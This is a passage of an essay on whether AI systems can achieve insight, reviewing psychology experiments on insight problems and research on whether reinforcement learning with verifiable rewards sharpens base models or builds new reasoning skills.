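The classic experiments for the business-as-usual view use nine dots in a three-by-three square. People must connect the dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen or retracing a line. Fewer than 5% of college students succeed within a few minutes. The lines must extend beyond the square, and Gestalt psychologists thought people fail because they see a square and stay inside it.

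If staying inside the square is the obstacle, telling people that they may leave it should bring a flash of insight. Weisberg and Alba tried this in 1981. Kershaw and Ohlsson (2001) report in *Training for Insight* that the hint helped only when combined with others that gave away part of the solution, such as the first line. People still had most of the problem to solve after the supposed mental block was removed. Weisberg and Alba concluded that psychologists had no evidence for insight as a special process, and Metcalfe and Wiebe agreed that this was true at the time.

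The experiments don't rule out restructuring. Weisberg and Alba also found that people did better when the dots no longer formed a square, or when they had practised drawing lines outside a figure, as the Gestalt explanation predicts. Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that the puzzle might require both an insight and a good deal of other work, in which case the hint supplied the insight and people failed at the rest. According to Chronicle and colleagues, Weisberg himself later classified the nine-dot problem as a hybrid rather than a pure insight problem, which makes it a poor test of whether pure insight exists.

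Kershaw and Ohlsson suspected that people attempting the nine-dot problem don't mind leaving the square but are reluctant to turn a corner where there is no dot. One group of 30 students did exercises that required such turns and crossing lines, a second group of 30 did exercises that avoided both, and a third group of 30 had no training. In the first group, 63% solved a variant of the nine-dot problem, compared with 27% of the second and 37% of the third. Of the 19 students in the first group who had done most of the exercises correctly, 17 solved the variant, but only two of the other 11 did. Ordinary practice can evidently teach a step that would otherwise look like insight, at least when the exercises resemble the test this closely.

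### Searching for a better description

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon (1990) accepted that people restructure problems but tried to explain restructuring as search. In their account, the solver searches on two levels. She first tries moves within one description of the problem, such as ways of placing dominoes on the cut chessboard, one of the problems they studied. When this seems to lead nowhere, she searches for another description.

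Nobody can try every possible description, so the solver needs rules of thumb. Kaplan and Simon proposed four. The most important for the chessboard is to notice what stays the same, such as the colours each domino covers. People who solved the puzzle quickly noticed this pattern earlier than others. On this account, people find the colour argument by paying attention to the right feature during failed attempts, and the failures help because they show what never changes.

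Defenders of a special process had argued that theories of step-by-step search explained many kinds of problem solving but made little progress on insight. Chronicle and colleagues treat Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception, which made some progress on a problem that most people find very hard.

Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich (1995), in *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?*, thought the finding about noticing was useful but objected that no result could prove the theory wrong. Its defenders can call any change in how people describe a problem a search among descriptions, and if the description never changes, they can say that the upper level contained only one description. When someone solves a problem in a surprising way, they can add another rule of thumb to explain it. So the theory allows insight to be search without showing that it is, and most of the explanation depends on which rules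 people use.

In *Process or Phenomenology*, Ormerod and Ross call for separate research on the feeling of insight and the process that generates discoveries. The experimental evidence for a distinctive feeling is much stronger than the evidence for a distinctive process. This removes one reason to think models need a special mechanism, but it doesn't show that they are good enough at every kind of ordinary thinking that insight requires.

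### The argument about models

The argument for models usually begins with recombination. Goedecke borrows J. R. R. Tolkien's image of the "leaf-mould of the mind", a compost heap in which old experiences turn into new ideas. A language model has far more material to recombine than any person. He adds that a base model's output resembles a stream of consciousness, full of quotations and sudden changes of topic, and finds it plausible that a good idea would occasionally appear in it.

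Even Kekulé's ring might fit this account, since chains of carbon and closed rings were both familiar before he combined them. But the argument has the same problem as Kaplan and Simon's theory. Once someone has had an idea, others can nearly always find older ideas that it combines. The account still has to explain how anyone picks the right combination from the enormous number of useless ones.

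Others stress that creativity comes in degrees. One participant in Demski's discussion argued that the useful question now was whether models could have novel insights reliably and with reasonable resources, rather than whether they could have them at all. With unlimited resources, almost any machine could solve any problem by brute force, so knowing that something is possible in principle tells us very little.

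In practical terms, the argument is that insight requires wide knowledge to supply ideas, a long search through combinations of them, and good checking to keep the combinations that work. Mathematics suits this method well because proofs can be checked without experiments. If the argument is right, developers can produce insight by giving models more knowledge, longer searches and better checking, without needing a new kind of thinking.

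Goedecke is sceptical about one version of this. He points out that a random number generator attached to a program that tests for primes will find new primes, but nobody would call the generator clever. It soon succeeds because about one in 230 numbers with 100 digits is prime. It would be very unlikely to find something that turned up once in ten trillion attempts. So the fact that a system generates and checks candidates doesn't settle how much the model contributes. A fairer measure is how many candidates the model needs compared with a random generator. If it succeeds in a thousand attempts where chance would need trillions, the success is mostly due to the model.

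Zahavy's later remark about scaling up current systems fits this view, but the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman made a bolder forecast. He received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Freiberger and Thomas (2026) report in *ICM 2026* that he ended his medal lecture by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years. He expected it to propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs, and thought that "some version of maths as it exists today will be lost".

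Tsimerman's forecast contradicts the view that systems that are good at answering questions will remain unable to ask new ones. A definition can change how a whole field describes its problems, much as counting colours changes how we describe the chessboard problem. He is an expert, and he had just announced that he was temporarily leaving mathematics to work for Google DeepMind. The move shows that he takes the forecast seriously, but it also gives him a stake in it.

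Terence Tao, who won a Fields Medal in 2006, told the same congress that the most valuable part of mathematics is the process by which a result becomes part of the theory that students learn, and that AI tools are least suited to optimising this process. Geordie Williamson, another speaker, said that proof and understanding have become increasingly separate since mathematicians used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. If they are right, AI could produce many correct proofs without doing the part of mathematics that matters most. But the theory that students learn surely includes insightful definitions, so Tsimerman was forecasting progress on some of this work too.

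### When a difference of degree acts like a difference of kind

The obvious weakness of the recipe of knowledge, search and checking is that the number of combinations grows so fast. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher whom Metcalfe and Wiebe quote, called the obstacle in a problem a "logical gap" and said that the wider the gap, the more ingenuity is needed to cross it. Suppose that crossing a gap takes several steps, each step offers 20 plausible options, and only one sequence works. Two steps give 20 × 20, or 400, possible sequences, five give 3.2 million, and ten give about ten trillion.

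With 20 options at each step, someone who can try 1,000 times as many sequences gains only a little over two steps, because three more steps would take 8,000 times as many. If the best human ideas are ten steps away and a model can manage five, it would need about three million times as much computation to catch up. A defender of the business-as-usual view could still call this a difference of degree, but in practice the model would never have the idea, and an observer would have trouble telling it from one that lacked a special faculty.

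The calculation assumes that the searcher learns nothing until the end. Simon and his colleagues pointed out that people rarely search like this and instead compare where they are with where they want to be, then choose moves that bring them closer. If a solver can tell after each step whether it was right, she needs at most 20 tries per step, or 200 for ten steps. Knowledge that cuts the plausible options at each step from 20 to five also reduces the ten trillion sequences to about ten million.

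| Steps in the leap | 20 options per step | 5 options per step | 20 options, with each step checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3,125 | 100 |
| 10 | about 10 trillion | about 10 million | 200 |

The best answer to the objection is that small improvements in judgement can make long leaps much easier, as long as the model makes them at every step. The number of attempts a leap needs grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a model that became four times better at guessing each of ten steps would need about a million times fewer attempts. It could seem to acquire insight suddenly even though no new mechanism had appeared inside it.

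Metcalfe and Wiebe's ratings complicate this answer, however. Directed search depends on a sense of getting warmer, and people report little of it on insight problems. If nothing guides the solver until the end, the column for checked steps doesn't apply. But people may have guidance that they can't feel. Jung-Beeman and colleagues describe experiments in which people who hadn't yet solved a word puzzle read the solution word faster than an unrelated word, so the answer was already partly active in their minds. Those puzzles are short, and nobody knows whether the same happens during long work on a scientific problem.

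The right idea may also be missing from the options. McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, called a solution creative if it uses concepts absent from the problem statement and the general knowledge surrounding it. His example was the mutilated chessboard problem, where the missing concept is colour. He warned against confusing creativity with difficulty. A model that has read thousands of arguments about colouring and parity may reach the concept of colour in a single step.

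Wide knowledge helps less when nobody has yet thought of the concept a problem requires. Defenders of the business-as-usual view can reply that people face the same difficulty. Kaplan and Simon held that humans can't search the space of all possible descriptions either, so if human insight is ordinary thinking, people must rely on knowledge and rules of thumb. Discovery would then require no special faculty, but models would still have to learn rules of thumb that work as well as people's.

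Intermediate results can also make the search shorter. If a ten-step gap has a recognisable halfway point, it requires two searches of 3.2 million sequences each instead of one search of ten trillion. Mathematicians create such intermediate points when they state a conjecture or introduce a definition, so a model that did this well, as Tsimerman expects, would make its later searches much easier. But someone has to recognise which points are useful, and although a program can check a finished proof, none can yet determine whether a definition will be fruitful. Wyeth would add that some conceptual steps have no halfway point.

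## Evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

If insight is ordinary thinking carried further, a model needs better judgement at every step, and reinforcement learning is the obvious way to train that judgement. But many researchers suspect that RLVR only sharpens the base model, meaning that it makes answers the model could already produce more probable without adding new ones.

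### How pass@k separates reliability from coverage

Scores based on a single attempt can't show whether reinforcement learning has expanded the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score has risen from 2% to 45%, although it can now solve only half as many problems.

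The loss shows up in pass@k once k is large. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The two models' curves cross near k = 35 samples. The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model has greater coverage, meaning that it can solve more problems at least once within a large, fixed number of samples.

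Sharpening alone wouldn't make the curves cross. If training only made existing solutions more probable, the trained model would stay ahead until the base model caught up at large k. A crossing means that the trained model has also become less likely to solve some problems. The averages can also hide newly solved problems, since a model that learned to solve one problem but lost the ability to solve two others would score the same as one that lost the ability to solve one and learned no new ones.

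In practice nobody knows p. A researcher could draw k samples and check whether any is correct, but the result would depend heavily on luck. It is better to draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. With eight samples, two of them correct, there are 70 ways to choose four, and 15 of these contain no correct answer. So pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. Putting 2/8 into the simpler formula gives 68%, and on average that formula underestimates pass@k.

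When k equals n, there is only one way to choose the samples, so the estimate for each problem is either 1 or 0. Each curve is therefore noisiest at its far end, which is the part the argument about coverage depends on. A problem that a model solves on average once in 1,024 attempts has only a 63% chance of counting as solved when researchers draw 1,024 samples.

### Coverage before and after training

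Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 problems of a demanding American school competition in 2024. The researchers sampled 128 answers per problem on some tests and 1,024 on others, including AIME24. They also tested programming and problems with pictures, but started from models already trained to follow instructions.

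The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on every test, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of quantitative questions, the base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested two trained models known for strong results on AIME24. One began nearly 30 points ahead, but the base models passed both as k increased. Programming and picture problems showed the same pattern.

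On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one part of a programming test, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues found little sign that the base model's greater coverage comes from lucky guesses. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 and the trained model for 23. The base model also still had greater coverage when the researchers raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling to match the base model's. This suggests that the gap is not only due to trained models writing less varied answers, which could hurt them when they get many attempts.

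A further test measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text. On two AIME24 problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities as low as those of the base model's more predictable answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contained these lines of reasoning. But two problems are very few, and perplexity averages over all the tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single step with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%. An insight could be such a step, so low perplexity doesn't show that the base model would have found it.

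In another experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves on 2,000 problems and tested it as training went on. The table gives percentages for new problems from the same collection and for MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems:

| Training steps | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
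| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps look like nearly pure sharpening. The model became far more reliable, while its coverage hardly changed, apart from a slight rise on MATH500. On the new problems, the next 300 steps raised the score by about three points at k = 1 and lowered it by more than four at k = 256.

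The small training set may explain part of that loss. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps cover the 2,000 training problems almost 29 times. By the end, the model scored 42.5% at k = 1 on its training problems but only 28.3% on new ones, so part of what it had learned was specific to the training set. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained on a larger scale could eventually overtake the base model.

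They also compared six training algorithms. With each one, the trained model's score at k = 1 was more than 40 points below the base model's score at k = 256. So even if RLVR only sharpens the base model, these algorithms achieved much less than sharpening could.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, used much larger samples and counted individual problems. For most models, they drew up to 8,192 answers per mathematics problem and up to 2,048 per problem in other fields, and they drew fewer for the largest models. If none of 8,192 answers is correct, one can be 95% confident that the model's success rate on that problem is below about one in 2,700.

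| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. ProRL's 163 losses against 36 gains can't be chance. Phi4-Reason-Plus had only 23 losses and 16 gains, and 39 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in three. Some changes would appear even if researchers sampled the same model twice, because a problem it rarely solves may be solved in one sample and not the other, so ProRL's 36 gains don't prove 36 new abilities. And 26 of ProRL's losses were on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where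 2,048 attempts give a model many chances to guess correctly.

Coverage can also understate what training achieves. In one set of puzzles, the solver has to colour a network of 20 points. ProRL's starting model almost never succeeded in one attempt but solved 90% of the puzzles within 4,096 attempts. After training, it solved 88% in one attempt. Someone who can't run thousands of attempts, or has no program to pick out the right one, would call this a new ability, although on a strict reading training added little, because nearly all the solutions were already within the starting model's coverage.

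Results varied on other puzzles. On a task called boxnet, ProRL solved more problems than the starting model at every sample size up to 16,384, where it solved 49% and the starting model 35%. On a leg-counting task, the starting model reached 40% with 1,024 attempts while ProRL stayed at 30%. Wu and colleagues had to adjust the scoring of the starting model because its answers often had the wrong format, and they suggest that RLVR partly teaches models to write answers in a form that the checking program accepts.

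After ProRL's training, the model's final answers became less varied. Their entropy, which is zero when all of a model's answers to a question agree, fell by about half, from 1.30 to 0.66, while accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 55% to 65%. Yet the model became slightly less certain of each token. A model's chains of thought can therefore look more exploratory while leading to the same answer more often. This is mostly good in mathematics, where a problem usually has one correct answer, but it would be a drawback in open-ended work that needs many different ideas.

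### Learning from another model's solutions

Yue and colleagues also evaluated a distilled model, a version of the 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by R1, its much stronger reasoning model. Unlike the version trained by reinforcement learning, the distilled model scored clearly higher than the base model at every k they tested. Training on solutions from a stronger model can evidently increase coverage.

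Wu and colleagues found something similar when they trained the same Qwen model in two ways, by imitating written solutions and by a form of RLVR called DAPO. On the Minerva test, the DAPO model solved 41% of problems with one attempt at each, and the imitating model solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the imitating model solved 67%, the starting model 63% and the DAPO model 55%. Imitation gave greater coverage than DAPO on five of the six tests, all except AIME24.

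But R1 had itself gone through RLVR. The success of distillation shows that a small model can learn from a stronger one, but not whether the stronger one gained its abilities through reinforcement learning or inherited them from its own base model. This also affects Wu and colleagues' counts, because four of the six models in the table started from models distilled from R1. Those models had already learned from the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning before researchers measured what a further round would add.

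Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR models' reasoning is "bounded by" that of their base models. They attribute this to the enormous number of possible texts. Nearly any text far from what the base model would write is nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps the model close to its original behavior. They limit this conclusion to current methods, and suggest that better exploration, or tasks in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns, might overcome the limit. Their experiments used open models from 2024 and early 2025 with at most 32 billion weights, so the results are not direct evidence about the much larger systems behind the mathematical results of 2026.

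### Why a model's own samples might hold it back

The "invisible leash" is the idea that a model can't learn from a correct answer it never samples. Wu and colleagues at first stated this as a theorem: if the base model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, training on its own samples can't raise that probability. The theorem is correct but, as they recognised, it hardly applies to language models, because they never give any token a probability of exactly zero. Every possible proof therefore has some tiny chance of being sampled.

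They therefore set a threshold, such as one in 10,000, below which an answer is so rare that training is unlikely to meet it. In a later revision, which drops the theorem, they work out what an ideal form of RLVR would do to rare answers. Let c be the total probability of all correct answers to a question. Training multiplies the weight of each correct answer by a factor w and then rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of a correct answer is

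w × c / (1 − c + w × c)

If the model starts with one correct answer in 1,000 and w is 1,000, the new probability is about 50%. So a process that creates no new answers can still reduce the average number of attempts needed to find a solution from about 1,000 to about two. If the critics' "spark" consists of moves that models can make but rarely do, sharpening might be enough to supply it.

The formula also implies that pass@k can't fall for any k, because correct answers only become more probable. The drops in the experiments must therefore come from something the formula leaves out. Real training uses small groups of samples, and it shares the same weights across all problems, so a change that improves results on one problem can worsen them on another.

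Training also raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so it doesn't favor insightful solutions over laborious ones. If a model reaches the right answer by checking cases 99 times for every time it finds a neat argument, the ratio will still be 99 to one after training.

The calculation treats each question separately, so it also leaves out any benefit from practicing on easier problems. Only experiments can measure how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its base model when it trains on thousands of problems.

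### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If training only brings out what a model already has, it may work without correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the Qwen mathematics model with rewards assigned at random raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The paper also reports gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 points from rewarding answers only for having the right format.

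Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. They should also push each token's probability up as often as down, and so have no effect at all. Shao and colleagues trace the effect they do have to GRPO's limit on the credit a token can earn in each round. A rare token soon reaches the limit, but unrewarded answers that contain it can still push its probability down. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at a probability of 0.90 never reaches it, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens but not common ones, and over many rounds the model does more of what it already tended to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes the effect as a change in how spread out the model's choices are, rather than as learning from the reward.

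Before reinforcement learning, this model already reasoned by writing computer code, without running it, in 65% of its answers. That share rose to over 90% when the model was trained with random or wrong rewards. This would raise its score if it is more often right when it reasons in code.

The result depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues found that rewards that worked for Qwen models often did nothing for Meta's Llama 3 or for OLMo 2, another open model family. They warn against drawing general conclusions about reinforcement learning from Qwen alone.

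The Qwen results may also be due to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen test problems in its training text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and inverted rewards and reached this conclusion. On this account, the rewards help the model recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located the network layers where this recall takes over. But it assumes that every question the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards had appeared in its training text, which is much of what it sets out to explain.

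Low starting scores may also inflate the reported gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. If an awkward prompt or a strict answer format lowers the score before training, some of the gain only reverses that effect.

Contamination and low starting scores make the gain less impressive as mathematics, but they aren't evidence that the model learned something new, because a remembered answer was already in the base model. The experiment shows that a large gain on a popular test can come entirely from what the model already had. It doesn't show that gains from true rewards always do, and it provides very little evidence about the model families where random rewards fail.

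### Gains with no training, or almost none

Another way to test the sharpening view is to sharpen a base model directly and see whether it performs as well as a model trained with reinforcement learning. Karan and Du (2025) did this without any training in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They took the probability that the base model gives to each complete answer, raised it to a power such as 2, and rescaled, so that answers that were already probable became more so.

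Most chatbots have a setting called temperature that seems to do the same, but it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.40 and leads to one complete answer. Opening B has a probability of 0.60 and leads to three complete answers with a probability of 0.20 each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so the model chooses A 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives 0.16 for A and 0.12 (3 × 0.04) for B, so the model chooses A 57% of the time. Sharpening whole answers favours an opening that leads to one likely answer over an opening whose probability is split among many.

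No computer can list every possible answer and square its probability, so Karan and Du approximate the result:

1. The model writes a stretch of text.
2. A program picks a random point in what it has written so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. The program compares the old and new versions and decides at random which to keep, with odds that favour the one the base model finds more probable.
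4. After several rounds, the model moves on to the next stretch.

They tested this method on three models, two of them again from the Qwen family (Qwen2.5) and the third Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. It nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, a programming test. The HumanEval result is less surprising because the GRPO model had been trained on mathematics, not programming. The method's answers also stayed varied enough that it did much better than the GRPO model when both had many attempts. It uses no verifier, but it takes considerably more computation per answer.

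Karan and Du's method sharpens the model towards probable answers rather than correct ones, so it works when the model's most probable answers tend to be right. If a correct answer is 100 times less probable than a popular mistake, squaring the probabilities makes it 10,000 times less probable. RLVR would make the correct answer more probable once it sampled it, because the verifier rewards a correct answer however rare it is. So the experiment shows that base models are better at ordinary problems than their usual answers suggest, but this kind of sampling would make a rare insight even less likely.

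*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest intervention. Researchers often adapt a model by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers, usually thousands or millions of them. Morris and colleagues developed a method, TinyLoRA, that needs far fewer. They report that a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights reached 91% on GSM8K after they used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers (26 bytes). On harder tests, including AIME and MATH500, they kept 90% of the improvement from training while adjusting a thousandth as many numbers. Training on written solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do equally well.

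The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little space to hold a course in arithmetic. The model must already have been able to solve the problems, and the 13 numbers made it do so more consistently. But GSM8K contains school-level problems, and the starting model was not a raw base model, because it had already learned to follow instructions, according to *TinyLoRA*, a summary on the education site DAIR.AI. The 91% is the model's final score, not its gain.

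A short hint can also make a large difference to what someone can solve. "Count the colours" takes 17 bytes and would be enough for many people to solve the cut chessboard problem, so a small update doesn't prove that a model's coverage has stayed the same. But the 13 numbers are the same for every problem, so they can't hold a separate hint for each one. They are more likely to change a general habit, such as how long the model works before it answers, which would help only if the model already has the knowledge the problem requires.

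## Evidence that reinforcement learning builds new skills

The case for sharpening relies heavily on base models overtaking trained ones when both get many attempts. The reliability of that comparison depends on how solved problems are counted, and the usual rule checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

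### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the base models' apparent coverage comes from correct answers with bad reasoning. In one example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B was asked for a distance inside a tetrahedron. It used a wrong formula, put wrong numbers into another, skipped the rest of the calculation and gave the correct answer, 104. It may have remembered the answer, since the problem comes from the 2024 competition.

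CoT-Pass@K, an alternative to pass@k, counts a right answer only if its chain of thought is also correct and complete. Suppose four of eight sampled answers are right, but only one of those four has sound reasoning. If we pick four of the eight at random, we get at least one right answer 99% of the time, but we get the soundly reasoned one only 50% of the time.

Two models with 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems produce over 61,000 solutions, too many to read. Wen and colleagues therefore had another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, check each solution three times for missing steps and errors of calculation, logic and concept. The researchers drew separate curves for solutions that passed at least one check, most checks or all three, and reviewed some of the verdicts on hard problems by hand.

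On the hardest tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up by pass@k with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by RLVR, much as Yue and colleagues had found. By the stricter CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the cutoff for the base model's training text. Training made less difference on MATH500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. It brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because that test contains a lot of physics and the model had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

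Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is the weak point. It has only 8 billion weights, and its verdicts on the same solution sometimes conflicted. If it wrongly passed 5% of flawed solutions, a base model with 100 lucky answers to a problem would almost certainly get credit for at least one. Such mistakes would narrow the gap between the models, so they can't explain the result. Wrongly rejecting good solutions is more worrying, because the instructions treat missing steps as errors and the judge may therefore fail solutions that are sound but brief. If base models write more of these brief solutions, part of the gap comes from how many steps the models write out.

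Lucky guesses can't fully explain why base models overtake trained ones either. Yue and colleagues also saw this happen on programming problems, where an answer has to pass every test. But the evidence from code is mixed, because Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model had a lasting advantage on recent programming problems.

Wen and colleagues also explain why RLVR might improve reasoning that the verifier never checks. Sound reasoning leads to right answers more often, so it gets more reward on average. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.38. Under GRPO, the average advantage is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.38, or about +1.9, for a sound solution and about −0.2 for an unsound one. Training therefore favours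 sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge an exception when the model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers.

This argument depends on the model already writing some sound solutions. It shows how training could make good reasoning more common, which is a form of sharpening. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, soundly reasoned solutions on AIME 2024 became more common within the first 20 steps. Such a quick gain is easier to explain if the model already had the ability. Yet after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, many of its solutions with correct answers still contained flawed reasoning.

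### How better steps add up

Sharpening can still produce an ability that looks new, because a long solution works only if every step is right. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, that chance rises to about 35%.

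| Steps | Whole chain at 50% per step | Whole chain at 90% per step | At least one success in 256 attempts at 50% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% | 0.02% |

A researcher who sampled 256 answers to the ten-step problem before training would most likely record it as unsolvable. After training, the model would solve it about one time in three, although it could already do each step.

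This can happen even if the model never solves the long problem during training. The model would hardly ever earn a reward on the ten-step problem, but a group of eight answers to a problem with only one such step contains both successes and failures more than 99% of the time, so the model can learn from the short problems and apply that learning to the long one.

Whether the result counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts we allow the old model. With about 4,700 attempts, it would have a 99% chance of solving the 10-step problem, so by a generous standard it could already solve that problem. It would need almost five million attempts for the same chance of solving the 20-step problem.

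The steps in a real solution aren't independent. A model that misinterprets the problem will probably get several steps wrong together, and one that checks its work can correct an earlier mistake. The calculation also assumes that the model can identify which steps to take.

### Training on single steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea directly. They invented four rule-based systems of symbols, so that the models couldn't have seen the problems before. In one, each element is three letters, and the solver combines two elements by adding the letters in matching positions, counting from A = 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other systems used coded directions, knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's cube.

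The researchers used 100 steps of GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion weights. All 12,800 training problems required a single operation, while the 800 test problems required two to five.

Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least once in eight attempts, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was 60%. The success rate on a whole problem also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The models evidently became able to do longer calculations by getting better at single operations.

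Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but 128 attempts are too few to show that the untrained models couldn't solve the problems. They calculate that a model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a success rate of about 2%. In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes all five about once in 400 attempts, so it would have a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 8,192. With that many attempts, the untrained models might show many of the abilities described as new.

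Training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models declined much less.

### Learning to combine skills

The problems in that experiment already state which operations to perform. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model how to combine operations. If f reverses a word and g doubles every letter, then f(g("cat")) is "ttaacc". A model might know both functions and still be unable to apply one to the result of the other.

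Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine functions they already know, and they regard this as a new skill. Their strongest evidence is that the skill carried over to a different task, in which the model had never practised combinations by reinforcement learning. The model only needed to have learned that task's basic skills beforehand. Yuan and colleagues also found that training the model to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect. Their data on Hugging Face include training sets of 500,000 problems each at levels 1 and 2, and a test set at level 8. The level presumably counts how many functions a problem chains together.

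Improvement at particular steps does not easily explain the carry-over, since the second task had different steps. But sharpening could still explain it if the base model already had a general ability to pass results from one operation to the next and rarely used it.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. The researchers used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. They first showed a model worked examples, including some two-part chains, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The model improved substantially. When they left the two-part chains out of the worked examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part.

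The difference may come from the length of the chains used at the start of training. A model that has never seen a chain might occasionally solve a two-part one but may fail nearly every attempt at a three-part one, leaving the algorithm almost nothing to reward. If so, reinforcement learning can extend a weak ability to combine skills, but the model must first get that ability from its base model or from examples.

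Combining problems has helped on ordinary mathematics too. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the answer to one supplies a number needed in the other. The researchers then tested models on chains of three problems:

| Model size (weights) | Accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning | Accuracy after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
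| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
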